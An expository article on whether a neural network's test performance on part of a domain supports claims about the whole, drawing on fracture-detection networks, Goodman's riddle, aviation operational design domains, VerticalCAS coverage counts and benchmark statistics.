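# Whether performance on part of a domain establishes performance on the whole, for neural networks

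## What it takes to reason from part of a domain to the whole

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so developers learn how well a network works mostly by testing it on inputs whose answers they already know. They can test only some inputs, and the network's users care about others, such as data from next year's patients or questions nobody has asked yet. How strongly success on the tested inputs supports expecting success on the rest is partly a statistical question. It is also an instance of the old philosophical problem of induction, which concerns reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

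### A fracture detector and its two domains

In 2022 the Radiological Society of North America ran a competition for networks that find broken neck bones on CT scans. Twelve institutions supplied 3,112 scans. The curators had excluded scans that showed earlier surgery, blurring from movement or only part of the neck, and scans made with contrast material, a dye that brightens blood vessels. They reserved 789 scans for the final scoring. Seven of the eight prize-winning networks averaged 91.0% accuracy on those scans, ranging from 88.6% to 92.6%.

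Hu, Patel and Ball (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, then ran the same seven networks on every neck scan that one Toronto trauma centre took of injured adults in its emergency department during 2022. Average accuracy was 91.8% on the 1,308 scans without contrast and 73.5% on the 521 scans with contrast, where individual networks ranged from 28.4% to 89.4%. The hospital had contributed scans of other patients to the competition, so it was not entirely unfamiliar.

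A *domain* is the set of inputs that a claim is about, together with how often each one occurs, where that matters. The *tested domain* is the set of inputs, conditions and test set-up on which somebody measured or proved performance. For the competition, it was filtered scans without contrast. Nearly half showed a fracture, because the organisers had asked each site for equal numbers of scans with and without fractures. The *claimed domain* is the wider class to which somebody extends the result. In the model card that Hu and colleagues published for the networks, it is adult emergency patients at a major trauma centre who have a neck CT after an injury. These patients often receive contrast as part of a full-body scan, so the claimed domain includes scans with contrast, which the tested domain lacks.

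A *distribution* assigns probabilities to inputs and their correct answers, and its *support* is the set of inputs it can produce. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as *in-distribution* when inputs and answers follow the same joint distribution as in training, and *out-of-distribution* when they do not. A *distribution shift* is a difference in the joint distribution between testing and use. There were at least two such shifts between the competition's data and the Toronto hospital's. Contrast scans lay outside the competition's support. Fractures lay inside it but were much rarer at the hospital, appearing in 4.2% of its scans without contrast, compared with 45.9% of scans in the competition's final test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the label "out-of-distribution" does not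 by itself determine what changed.

### How much the untested part can matter

Simple arithmetic limits what a test result can establish. Suppose the tested domain has weight *w* in the claimed domain, so that a share *w* of the inputs in use falls inside it. Every error in use happens either inside the tested domain or outside it, never both. The probability of an error is therefore the probability of an error inside plus the probability of an error outside, and each of those is the chance of landing there multiplied by the error rate there:

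overall error = *w* × (tested error) + (1 − *w*) × (error on the rest)

If a network is 99% accurate when tested on inputs that make up 80% of use, those inputs contribute 0.8 × 1% = 0.8 percentage points of overall error. The untested 20% contributes between 0 points, if the network gets all of it right, and 20 points, if it gets all of it wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 79.2% to 99.2%.

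The width of that range is 1 − *w*, whatever the test score. Raising the tested accuracy from 99% to 100% moves the range to 80–100%, and adding ten thousand test questions of the same sort does not narrow it. For a fixed *w*, the range narrows only with a *bridging assumption*, an extra premise that would extend the result from the tested domain to the claimed one. For example, if tested accuracy is 99% and we have reason to assume at most 5% error on the untested fifth, we can conclude that overall accuracy is at least 98.2%. With the same test score, claiming 95% overall requires defending an error rate of no more than 21% on that fifth.

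In the Toronto figures, scans without contrast made up 71.5% of the total, and the networks averaged 91.8% accuracy on them. Those two figures alone would allow an average overall accuracy anywhere between about 66% and 94%; it was 86.6%. Overall accuracy varied widely between networks. The network entered as Selim reached 91.0%, while the one entered as Skecherz reached 66.6% because it reported a fracture on almost every contrast scan.

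Collapses of that size are not typical. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies that tested diagnostic networks both on data like their training data and on outside data. They found a median fall of about 0.03 in AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more. The bottom of the range is therefore usually far too pessimistic a forecast. But anyone who forecasts from how radiology networks usually perform is adding a bridging assumption, and that assumption would have been false for the Skecherz network.

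The same identity holds for any number of parts. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, treats all data as a mixture of groups, such as hospitals, with one set of weights in training and another in testing. Overall error is then the weighted sum of the groups' error rates. If only the weights change, the known group error rates are enough to compute the new overall error. But if a group had weight zero in the test, its error rate is unknown and can't be included in the sum.

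### Every input, the average input, each subgroup

Overall accuracy is an average, but people who quote it often mean something stronger. "The network works" may mean that the network is correct on every input in the domain, that it is correct on average, in some stated share of the cases that come up, or that it is correct often enough within each subgroup that matters, such as patients who have a fracture.

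A single wrong answer refutes the claim that a network is correct on every input. Establishing that claim requires a proof or a check of the entire domain; a score on a sample can't do it. A claim about average performance can still be true if wrong answers are few, wherever they fall, but a claim about a subgroup depends on how many fall in that subgroup. If the overall error rate is *E* and a subgroup makes up a share *g* of the domain, errors could be concentrated in that subgroup, making its error rate as high as *E*/*g* (or 100%, if *E*/*g* is larger than one).

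Medical screening comes close to this worst case because disease is rare. On the Toronto scans without contrast, Speedrun was the most accurate of the seven networks, at 96.1%. It misclassified 51 of the 1,308 scans, including 38 of the 55 with fractures. A program that answered "no fracture" every time would have scored 95.8% and beaten the other six networks.

The same thing happens in the averages for all seven networks. Between the competition and the hospital's scans without contrast, accuracy rose slightly, from 91.0% to 91.8%, even though sensitivity, the share of fractures found, fell from 87.2% to 67.0%. Specificity, the share of unfractured necks that the networks cleared, fell only from 94.3% to 92.9%. The mixture identity, with fractured and unfractured necks as the two parts, explains why accuracy didn't fall. Fractures had 45.9% of the weight in the competition but only 4.2%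 in the hospital, so accuracy there depended mostly on specificity.

Gains and losses on individual questions can also cancel, so a model's total score can look stable even when its answers are not. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports figures from a dataset in which experimenters added irrelevant text to test questions for language models. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median net change in score was under one percentage point, but the median of the average absolute change per question was nearly seven points.

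### Goodman's riddle and the test set

More careful counting cannot solve a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, when he argued that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit all the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after *t*. Scorzato (2025) stresses in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that solving the case of this one word would not be enough, because the riddle concerns which scientific generalisations should be extended to new cases at all.

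Rival rules of this sort are easy to construct. *Law without law* (2017) gives a formula that turns any yes-or-no rule into a second rule with the same answer on every input up to length *N* and the opposite answer on every longer input. No test on inputs up to length *N* can tell the two apart. If a domain has *k* untested inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, then 2^*k* different rules agree on everything tested. With ten untested inputs, that is 1,024 rules, exactly one of which is right on all of them. If all these rules are treated as equally likely, expected accuracy on the untested inputs is 50%, however good the test score was. Expecting better accuracy requires a reason to favour some of these rules over others.

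Test results raise the same problem, even without invented words. Reynolds gives the example of a language model that scores well on legal questions when it is given the relevant documents. Its successes fit the description "general legal reasoning", but they fit "answering legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources" just as well. These descriptions imply different results when a lawyer asks for research that requires finding current law. Testing the model on more questions from the same narrow source may not distinguish any of the descriptions from the others.

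In the fracture competition, the Selim network got 723 of the 789 final scans right and the network entered as Harshit got 722, but on the hospital's contrast scans Selim scored 89.4% and Harshit 60.7%. Hu and colleagues used heat maps to show which image regions most influenced the networks' outputs. Those regions included blood vessels in 39 of the 69 contrast scans that most of the networks wrongly flagged. A small bright vessel next to the spine can look like a chip of bone. Perhaps "finds fractures" and "finds bright fragments beside the bone" described some of these networks about equally well on scans without bright vessels. A feature that predicts the right answer only inside the tested domain is a *shortcut*.

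One reply to Goodman is to prefer the simplest rule, but simplicity depends on the language in which the rule is stated, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). "Green" looks simpler than "grue" because defining "grue" requires a date, but a speaker who starts from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" has to define green as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards". Aaronson thinks people who choose their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. Goodman's answer was to trust entrenched predicates, those with a record of successful use in past predictions. Both replies help when a person chooses the concepts.

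Training determines which features a neural network relies on. In an ordinary program, a special case for long inputs or for contrast scans would be a line of code that a reviewer could find. A trained network has only numerical parameters to inspect, and the features they encode need not match any word in a human language. Cameron Buckner connects this to Goodman's riddle of induction in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Buckner suggests that people find the similarity of green things obvious because noticing it was useful to their ancestors. Deep networks don't share that ancestry, and some of the features they rely on are incomprehensible to humans.

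Even on one small task, a network can switch from one rule to another without any change in its score on the training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. A network can fit its training sums perfectly either by storing the answers or by calculating each one. Some networks fit the training sums early but begin to get new sums right only after much more training. Researchers have identified the learned rule in networks this small, but Zhao warns that finding a clean mechanism for modular addition does not imply that a network uses an equally clean one for language or planning.

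### Four kinds of bridging assumption

Since the test results cannot choose between the rival rules, something else has to. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the structure of the argument into a short formula, *M* ∧ *A* → *I*: the measured performance *M* together with assumptions *A* implies the inference *I*. In terms of the mixture identity, *A* has to put a limit on the error outside the tested domain. Four kinds of assumption can do this. (Where a claim needs several steps in a row, Reynolds adds, each can be sound and the chain can still fail.)

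One way to reason from part to whole is *sampling*. If the test items are independent random draws from the claimed domain, and played no part in building the network, the score estimates average accuracy over that domain, and more items make the estimate more precise. Even modest claims depend on this. The 789 competition scans will never come up again in a clinic, so those particular scans make up practically none of the network's future use. They are relevant to future patients only as a sample of some larger class. They could not be a sample of contrast scans, because contrast scans had no chance of being selected.

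*Similarity of distributions* is the assumption that the two domains differ only by a limited amount or in a known way. Under *covariate shift*, for example, the frequency of the inputs changes but the correct answer to each stays the same. Such assumptions allow definite predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. If the hospital's scans without contrast differed from the competition's only in having a lower fracture rate, accuracy on them could be predicted by reweighting the competition's sensitivity and specificity to that rate, 4.2%. This gives a predicted accuracy of 94.0%. The measured accuracy was close, at 91.8%, but sensitivity was 67.0% rather than the 87.2% used in the calculation.

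*Known structure of the network and the task* can justify reasoning from part of a domain to the whole without sampling. If engineers could prove that a network's output depended only on the bone in the image, and if contrast left the appearance of bone unchanged, nobody would need a separate test on contrast scans. Proofs about neural networks can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried, but they establish only the stated property, and only for that region.

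The remaining kind is *observed correlation between domains*. Across many earlier networks, accuracy on one domain has correlated with accuracy on another, so a new network's score on one predicts its score on the other. The fracture networks give this little support. Of the seven, the network that ranked first on the competition's final scans ranked fourth on the hospital's contrast scans, and the network that ranked sixth ranked second. But seven networks within four points of one another are too few, and too close together, to establish whether a wider spread of networks would have shown a trend.

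## How to state the tested domain and the claimed domain

Nobody can check a bridging assumption until the tested and claimed domains are written down. People mainly specify a domain with a formal condition, a table of parameters and ranges, a sampling procedure, or the name of a task. These methods differ in whether they specify which inputs belong to the domain and how often each occurs, and the name of a task specifies neither.

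### Conditions, tables, samples and names

A formal condition is a yes-or-no test that anyone can apply to an input, such as "sequences of at most 40 symbols" or "the other aircraft is less than 1,500 feet above or below". A single condition can cover infinitely many inputs, and a mathematical proof about a network has to start from one, as the proofs about collision-avoidance networks do. But a formal condition doesn't specify how often each input occurs, and it works only when the domain can be defined by measurable quantities. For example, no practical set of inequalities on pixel values picks out the photographs that contain a runway.

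Engineers who work with photographs describe the situation in which the camera takes them. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. They describe the landing approach with six ranges. For example, the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a glide path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. They also require that the runway has standard striped markings at its threshold, that the aircraft is in position to land on only one runway, and that all of that runway is visible.

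A table like this is an *operational design domain* (ODD), a list of the conditions, with ranges, under which designers intend a system to work. A reviewer can use the table to decide whether a given approach falls within the ODD. Six numbers don't determine most of what a photograph shows, so Cappi and colleagues also translate conditions such as weather into image properties such as brightness and contrast.

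A sampling procedure defines a domain by how its members are collected, as in "every neck scan that one trauma centre took of injured adults in 2022". The procedure fixes how often each kind of case appears, and statistical inference from test items depends on it. But it doesn't list the conditions a case must meet, so a doctor at another hospital can't tell from it whether next year's patients belong to the domain.

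The last way to specify a domain is to name the task in ordinary language, such as "finding neck fractures" or "legal reasoning". Cappi and colleagues begin with something close to a name, the set of all images that could be seen during a landing, and call it "unexploitable". Two competent engineers could disagree about whether that set includes a runway under snow or a picture taken through a wet lens, and the name would not settle the question. A name is the weakest specification because almost no result can refute a claim about the domain it describes. If a fracture detector fails on contrast scans, its developer can reply that they were never part of the task, but could have counted them if the detector had succeeded. The name is still useful as a record of what people want from the system, which the other specifications are attempts to capture.

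### The ODD on roads and in the air

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. A standard from SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines it as the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function, including limits on geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. A later standard, ISO 34503, separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real-world conditions the system may meet. Cappi and colleagues explain that nobody can fully specify the target domain. Designers have to bring the ODD as close to it as they can and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD.

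The switch-off rule affects overall error because it limits how much the software is used in untested conditions. If a car's software always hands over to the driver when the car leaves the tested conditions, the test result covers nearly everything the software does. The claim then depends on how reliably the car detects that it has left those conditions.

A domain described only by a range for each parameter can include impossible situations. A car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, for example, so a table that lists speeds and turning radii separately includes combinations that no car can perform. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the *taxonomy* of an operational design domain (ODD), which is its parameters and their ranges, from its *ontology*, which is the relations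 among them.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an *operational domain* for the whole system and a more detailed *operational design domain* (ODD) for the part that contains the network. In the ODD, the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Developers use the ODD first to select and prepare their data and later to monitor the data that arrive in operation.

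### What EASA asks for

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Test data are *complete* if they include every combination of conditions, and *representative* if those combinations occur in the right proportions. In the error sum, completeness means that the error rate is known for every part of the domain, and representativeness means that each part has the proper weight.

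A test set can be complete or representative without being both. A test set with exactly one case from every combination is complete, but it is representative only if all the combinations are equally common in use. A large random sample of ordinary flights is representative but may contain no rare emergencies.

How much completeness is "necessary" remains open. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) takes the strictest reading, under which every combination of parameter values needs at least one test case. A companion paper on representativeness, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), says EASA anticipates only *pairwise* coverage under another objective, meaning that each value of one parameter must appear with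 each value of every other parameter. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) adds that EASA gives little guidance on how to derive the ODD.

These expectations are guidance for applicants, and the rules that will follow them are unfinished. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, it released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present. In the 2024 issue, EASA wrote that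 it would not at first accept machine-learning components for the most safety-critical functions.

### Counting the cells of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Its neural network bases each advisory on five variables. To measure coverage, the researchers divide each variable's range into bins. Each combination of one bin per variable is a *cell*, and a cell counts as covered if at least one row of test data falls inside it.

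| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

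Multiplying the bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advisory divides that by 32 × 9 = 288, which leaves 192,000 cells.

Two physical constraints then shrink the grid further. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. The other aircraft flies level, so the gap can close no faster than the system's own aircraft can climb or descend, which is 3,200 feet per minute or about 53 feet per second. A vertical gap of under 100 feet at closest approach counts as a conflict. With *τ* seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

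*h*max = 100 + 53.3 × *τ* feet, up to the limit of 1,500.

With 10 seconds left, this gives 633 feet, so a cell with the other aircraft 900 feet above is excluded. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range is included. The remaining constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart because the system's own aircraft is below the other and descending, or above it and climbing.

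After both rules are applied, 76,416 cells remain. Testing the centre of each cell against the rules reproduces that number exactly. In this test, the moving-apart rule halves the grid to 96,000 cells, and the altitude rule removes another 19,584.

The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that the constraints allow (2.62%). So the constraints had excluded more than two thirds of the cells that the data reached. Each row is one moment in a simulated encounter, and moments from similar encounters fall in the same cells, so nearly two million rows can still miss 97% of the grid. Pairwise coverage would be much less demanding, because the three variables that still vary form only 11,120 pairs of bins.

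Nobody designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not reflect badly on the network. Developers can turn each of the 74,415 missing cells into a new scenario and run it. Coverage counts every cell equally, however common or rare, so 2.62% coverage does not mean that the data represent 2.62% of real encounters. The tested share of real encounters could be large if they fall mostly in the same few cells as the simulated ones, or close to zero if they don't.

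### What the reductions leave out

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative, meaning that they discard only combinations that are provably impossible or not critical. That description is fair for the altitude rule, which depends on how far an aircraft can move. The moving-apart rule is harder to defend. An aircraft that is 200 feet below another and descending, with 40 seconds to go, is safe as long as it keeps descending. If a faulty network issued a climb instruction, the aircraft would have ample time to reach the other one's altitude. Such an error may be unlikely, but a test of the network should establish whether it is.

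The largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from fixing two variables, for different reasons. The previous advisory was fixed because it keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are. That may be sensible for a study of encounter geometry, but the network still uses the previous advisory, and could give good advice after "climb" and bad advice after "descend" in the same geometry. Once all nine values of the previous advisory share a bin, a single row with any one of them counts as covering the cell.

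The other aircraft's vertical speed was removed from the grid because the simulations had held it constant, although real aircraft climb and descend during encounters. Removing it does no harm if the claim is that VerticalCAS has full coverage of encounters with level traffic. If the claim is about encounters in general, removing it leaves the untested vertical speeds out of the claimed domain, so they no longer count as a gap in coverage. Measured against the original grid, the data can cover at most 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the 55,296,000 cells, or about 0.1%.

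Stefani and colleagues explain how to add the variable back. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, the gap can close at up to 6,400 feet per minute, the sum of their maximum speeds, so the full altitude range matters from about 13 seconds before closest approach instead of 26. The altitude rule would remove a smaller share of the cells, and the grid would be 32 times as large.

Another reason to write ranges down is that they can differ between papers on the same system. The companion paper, by the same team in the same year, uses altitudes of up to 2,800 feet either way and times of 0 to 40 seconds. The researchers explain that they adapted the values to their scenarios and that the numbers matter less to them than the method. But without the ranges, a reader can't tell which of the two domains "VerticalCAS coverage" refers to.

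### Filling the cells in the right proportions

For representativeness, Stefani and colleagues take one variable at a time and compare the data with a *target distribution*, the proportions that the developer expects in use. They again divide the range into bins. If *P*(*x*) is the target share of bin *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

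The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the target and the data have the same share of cases in every bin, and it grows fastest when the data have few cases in a bin where the target has many. Suppose the target splits cases evenly between two bins, but the data are split 90% to 10%. With natural logarithms, the overrepresented bin contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and the underrepresented one 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, for a total of 0.51. EASA sets no thresholds, so the researchers chose their own, rating anything below 0.05 "Excellent" and anything from 0.5 upwards "Fail".

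The relative altitude data was largely complete but not representative. It filled 89.65% of the 100 bins, but its divergence from the target distribution was 1.04, a clear "Fail". The simulated aircraft mostly stayed within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the target distribution was far more spread out. For time to closest approach, the data filled every bin and the divergence was 0.0002.

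The altitude result needs care because the target was an assumption. The researchers had no operational records, so they chose a broad bell curve using expert judgement, and they acknowledge that real encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. This means the "Fail" may be due to a poor target as much as to poor data. Empty bins also have a large effect on the divergence. The formula would give infinity for a bin with target weight and no data, so the researchers assign each empty bin a share of one in a million. With an even target over 100 bins, seven empty bins are then enough for a "Fail", even if the data match the target perfectly everywhere else. The researchers therefore want every bin filled before anyone relies on the divergence.

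They originally planned to use the chi-squared test, which EASA names among the methods it anticipates. For each bin, the test divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results. It rejects the match if the sum exceeds a cut-off that depends on the number of bins but not on the amount of data. If the amount of data doubles while the proportions stay the same, each squared difference quadruples and each expected count doubles, so the sum doubles.

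If two bins should each hold 50% of the rows but hold 50.2% and 49.8%, the chi-square statistic for 10,000 rows is 0.16, far below the cut-off of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows, the same mismatch gives 31.5, and the test rejects the match. A developer wants to know how large the difference is, but with this much data the test mostly shows that some difference exists. The test also assumes independent draws, but the rows are successive moments of the same encounters. In the experiments, it rejected the match for time to closest approach whatever the number of bins, although those data were almost perfectly uniform.

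To remove the effect of sample size, the researchers also report Cramér's *V*, which they define as the square root of the chi-squared sum divided by the number of rows. Their printed values do not fit that definition. For time to closest approach they give *V* = 0.0013, which with at most 1.97 million rows implies a chi-squared sum below 4. With 100 bins, the test rejects only when the sum exceeds about 123, so it could not have rejected that variable. The figures make more sense if the calculation also divided by the number of bins minus one. If so, the *V* for altitude, printed as 0.17 and rated "Good", would be about 1.7 under the stated definition. Altitude would then fail by a wide margin, in agreement with the divergence.

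### Hulls, spheres and density estimates

Each additional variable with ten bins multiplies the number of cells in the grid by ten, so a system with twenty such variables has 10^20 cells, more than anyone could test. Several researchers have tried to measure coverage from the shape of the data instead.

The simplest shape is the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every sample. It has a clear boundary, but new samples inside it don't change it, so a hull with a nearly empty middle scores as well as a full one. It is also hard to compute with many variables. As Christensen and colleagues point out, a hull can also enclose conditions that lie outside the true ODD. The VerticalCAS constraints, for example, permit an encounter with the other aircraft 1,500 feet above and the system's own aircraft almost level. They also permit one with the other aircraft just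 below and the system's own aircraft descending at full speed. Halfway between these encounters, the other aircraft is about 750 feet above and the system's own aircraft is descending. The hull includes this midpoint, although the moving-apart rule excludes it.

An alternative is to draw a sphere around each sample and measure the space that the spheres fill. This follows the data more closely, but the result depends on the chosen radius, and with a large radius the measured coverage can exceed 100%.

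Density estimates replace the hard spheres with smooth bumps that fade with distance, so regions with few samples have low density. Stefani and colleagues report that density estimates scale better than hulls. Christensen and colleagues use such bumps to define the ODD itself. They place a bump on each recorded condition, combine the bumps into a score between 0 and 1, and count a condition as inside the ODD if its score passes a threshold. To keep the number of settings manageable, they assume that variables are independent close to each sample. Where that assumption is false, adding samples may not remove the error.

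A domain drawn around recorded data has another drawback, which is that it ends where the recordings end. If no recorded aircraft climbed, climbing aircraft fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), so the tested domain has determined the claimed one. This is acceptable if operators keep the system inside that boundary, but finding out what the recordings missed requires a description of the claimed domain from another source.

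### One row in a cell

Stefani and colleagues say explicitly that even running all the missing scenarios and covering all 76,416 cells would not show that the network behaves correctly. Their script checks whether each cell contains a row, not what advisory the network gave there. They borrow a point from software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the fault corrupts the program's state and the error then reaches the output.

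Checking the advisories as well would show whether the network is right at the tested points, but little about the inputs between them. A VerticalCAS cell is 30 feet high, 200 feet per minute wide and one second long, and it contains infinitely many inputs. Extending one correct answer to the whole cell requires assuming that the right advice and the network's advice both stay the same throughout it. This is a small-scale bridging assumption, and it is most doubtful in cells where the right advice changes from "climb" to "descend". Smaller cells make the assumption more plausible but require more tests.

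Tests that cover the inputs may still cover the network's internal values unevenly, because the network may map very different inputs to nearly the same internal values, or similar inputs to very different ones.

### Writing both domains down

In a paper for aviation regulators, EASA suggests asking applicants what the boundaries of a system's intended domain are and what the system should not be used for. The answers are easiest to compare when the same form is used for the tested domain and the claimed domain. The form below is filled in for the VerticalCAS simulations and for the broad claim that the system gives safe advice in real encounters.

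| What to write down | Tested domain | Claimed domain |
|---|---|---|
| What one input is | One moment of a simulated encounter | One moment of a real encounter |
| Range of each condition | Up to 1,500 ft apart in altitude, 0–60 s to closest approach, own vertical speed up to 3,200 ft/min | The same |
| Conditions held fixed | The other aircraft flies level | None; it may climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min |
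| Conditions nobody tracked | Previous advisory | None; all nine values count |
| Combinations left out, and why | Those that the simulations happened to miss | Those from which no advice could lead to a collision |
| How often each combination occurs | As the simulations produced it, mostly near equal altitude | As in air traffic, which requires surveillance records |
| Test set-up | Software flies the advised manoeuvre | A pilot flies it |

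Each row in which the columns differ needs either more testing or its own assumption that the tested result carries over. In this example, someone would have to show that the network's advice is as good when the other aircraft is climbing as when it is flying level, and that pilots follow the advice about as promptly as the software did.

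## From test questions to the population they represent

Even when the tested and claimed domains match in every row of such a form, a test contains only some of the possible inputs, and users will enter others. The smallest generalization anyone makes from a test is from its questions to the population of similar questions. Standard statistical methods work well for this step if the questions are a random sample of that population, but test builders rarely choose them at random.

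### Two meanings of one score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is its accuracy on all potential questions similar to them.

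Even benchmark accuracy is uncertain, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) therefore gives each question its own probability *p* of a correct answer. If a benchmark has *n* questions and the model answers each one *k* times, the squared standard error of its score is

(variance of *p* between questions) / *n* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*n* × *k*).

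The left-hand term reflects chance in which questions are in the benchmark, and the right-hand term reflects chance in the answers. Both contribute to the uncertainty in generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the right-hand term applies and the interval is narrower.

Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Suppose also that a model's chance of success, *p*, is 95% on three quarters of the population and 35% on the rest, which averages 80%. The variance of *p* between questions is then 0.0675, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0925.

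| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points |

With one answer per question, the two variances add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. That gives the textbook standard error for a score of 80% on 198 independent questions, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, either way, from 74.4% to 85.6%. Running the same questions again soon stops helping, because the choice of questions alone contributes a standard error of 1.8 points, which only more questions can reduce.

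Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose a second model averages 77% on the same questions, with ten answers to each and similar random variation in its answers. The standard error of the three-point gap is about 1 point for benchmark accuracy, so the gap is real on these questions. But if the models are good at different questions, so that the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for generalised accuracy is 2.3 points. The 95% interval then runs from −1.6 to 7.6, and another 198 questions might reverse the order. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real models may differ in this way on GPQA-Diamond.

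### Mixed models, step by step

Keller and colleagues compare plain averaging with a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM), which also estimates how hard each question is.

1. Record every answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, along with the language model and the question.
2. Convert the probability of a right answer into log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 80% becomes 1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.
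3. Write the log-odds for model *m* on question *i* as a sum, logit(*p*) = *a*ₘ + *q*ᵢ. The ability *a*ₘ is a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each model. The easiness *q*ᵢ is a *random effect*, which the GLMM treats as a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.
4. Find the abilities and the *σ* that make the recorded answers most probable.
5. Average *p* over the whole bell curve, including questions that nobody wrote, to get generalised accuracy.

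The averaging in the last step is necessary. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly has a 60% chance on a question one unit of log-odds harder and a 92% chance on a question one unit easier. Those two chances average 76%, so using the 80% figure would overstate the model's average accuracy.

The choice of random effects determines which population the result covers. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares several language models on the same yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. It treats the papers as a random effect and the questions as fixed effects, so the comparison extends to similar papers but not to other questions.

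Larger models of this kind add levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, nests repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. When a group has little data, the model also uses data from the other groups to estimate that group's score, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. For instance, a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another reasoning test that has only a few questions. Pooling makes estimates more stable, provided the groups are alike.

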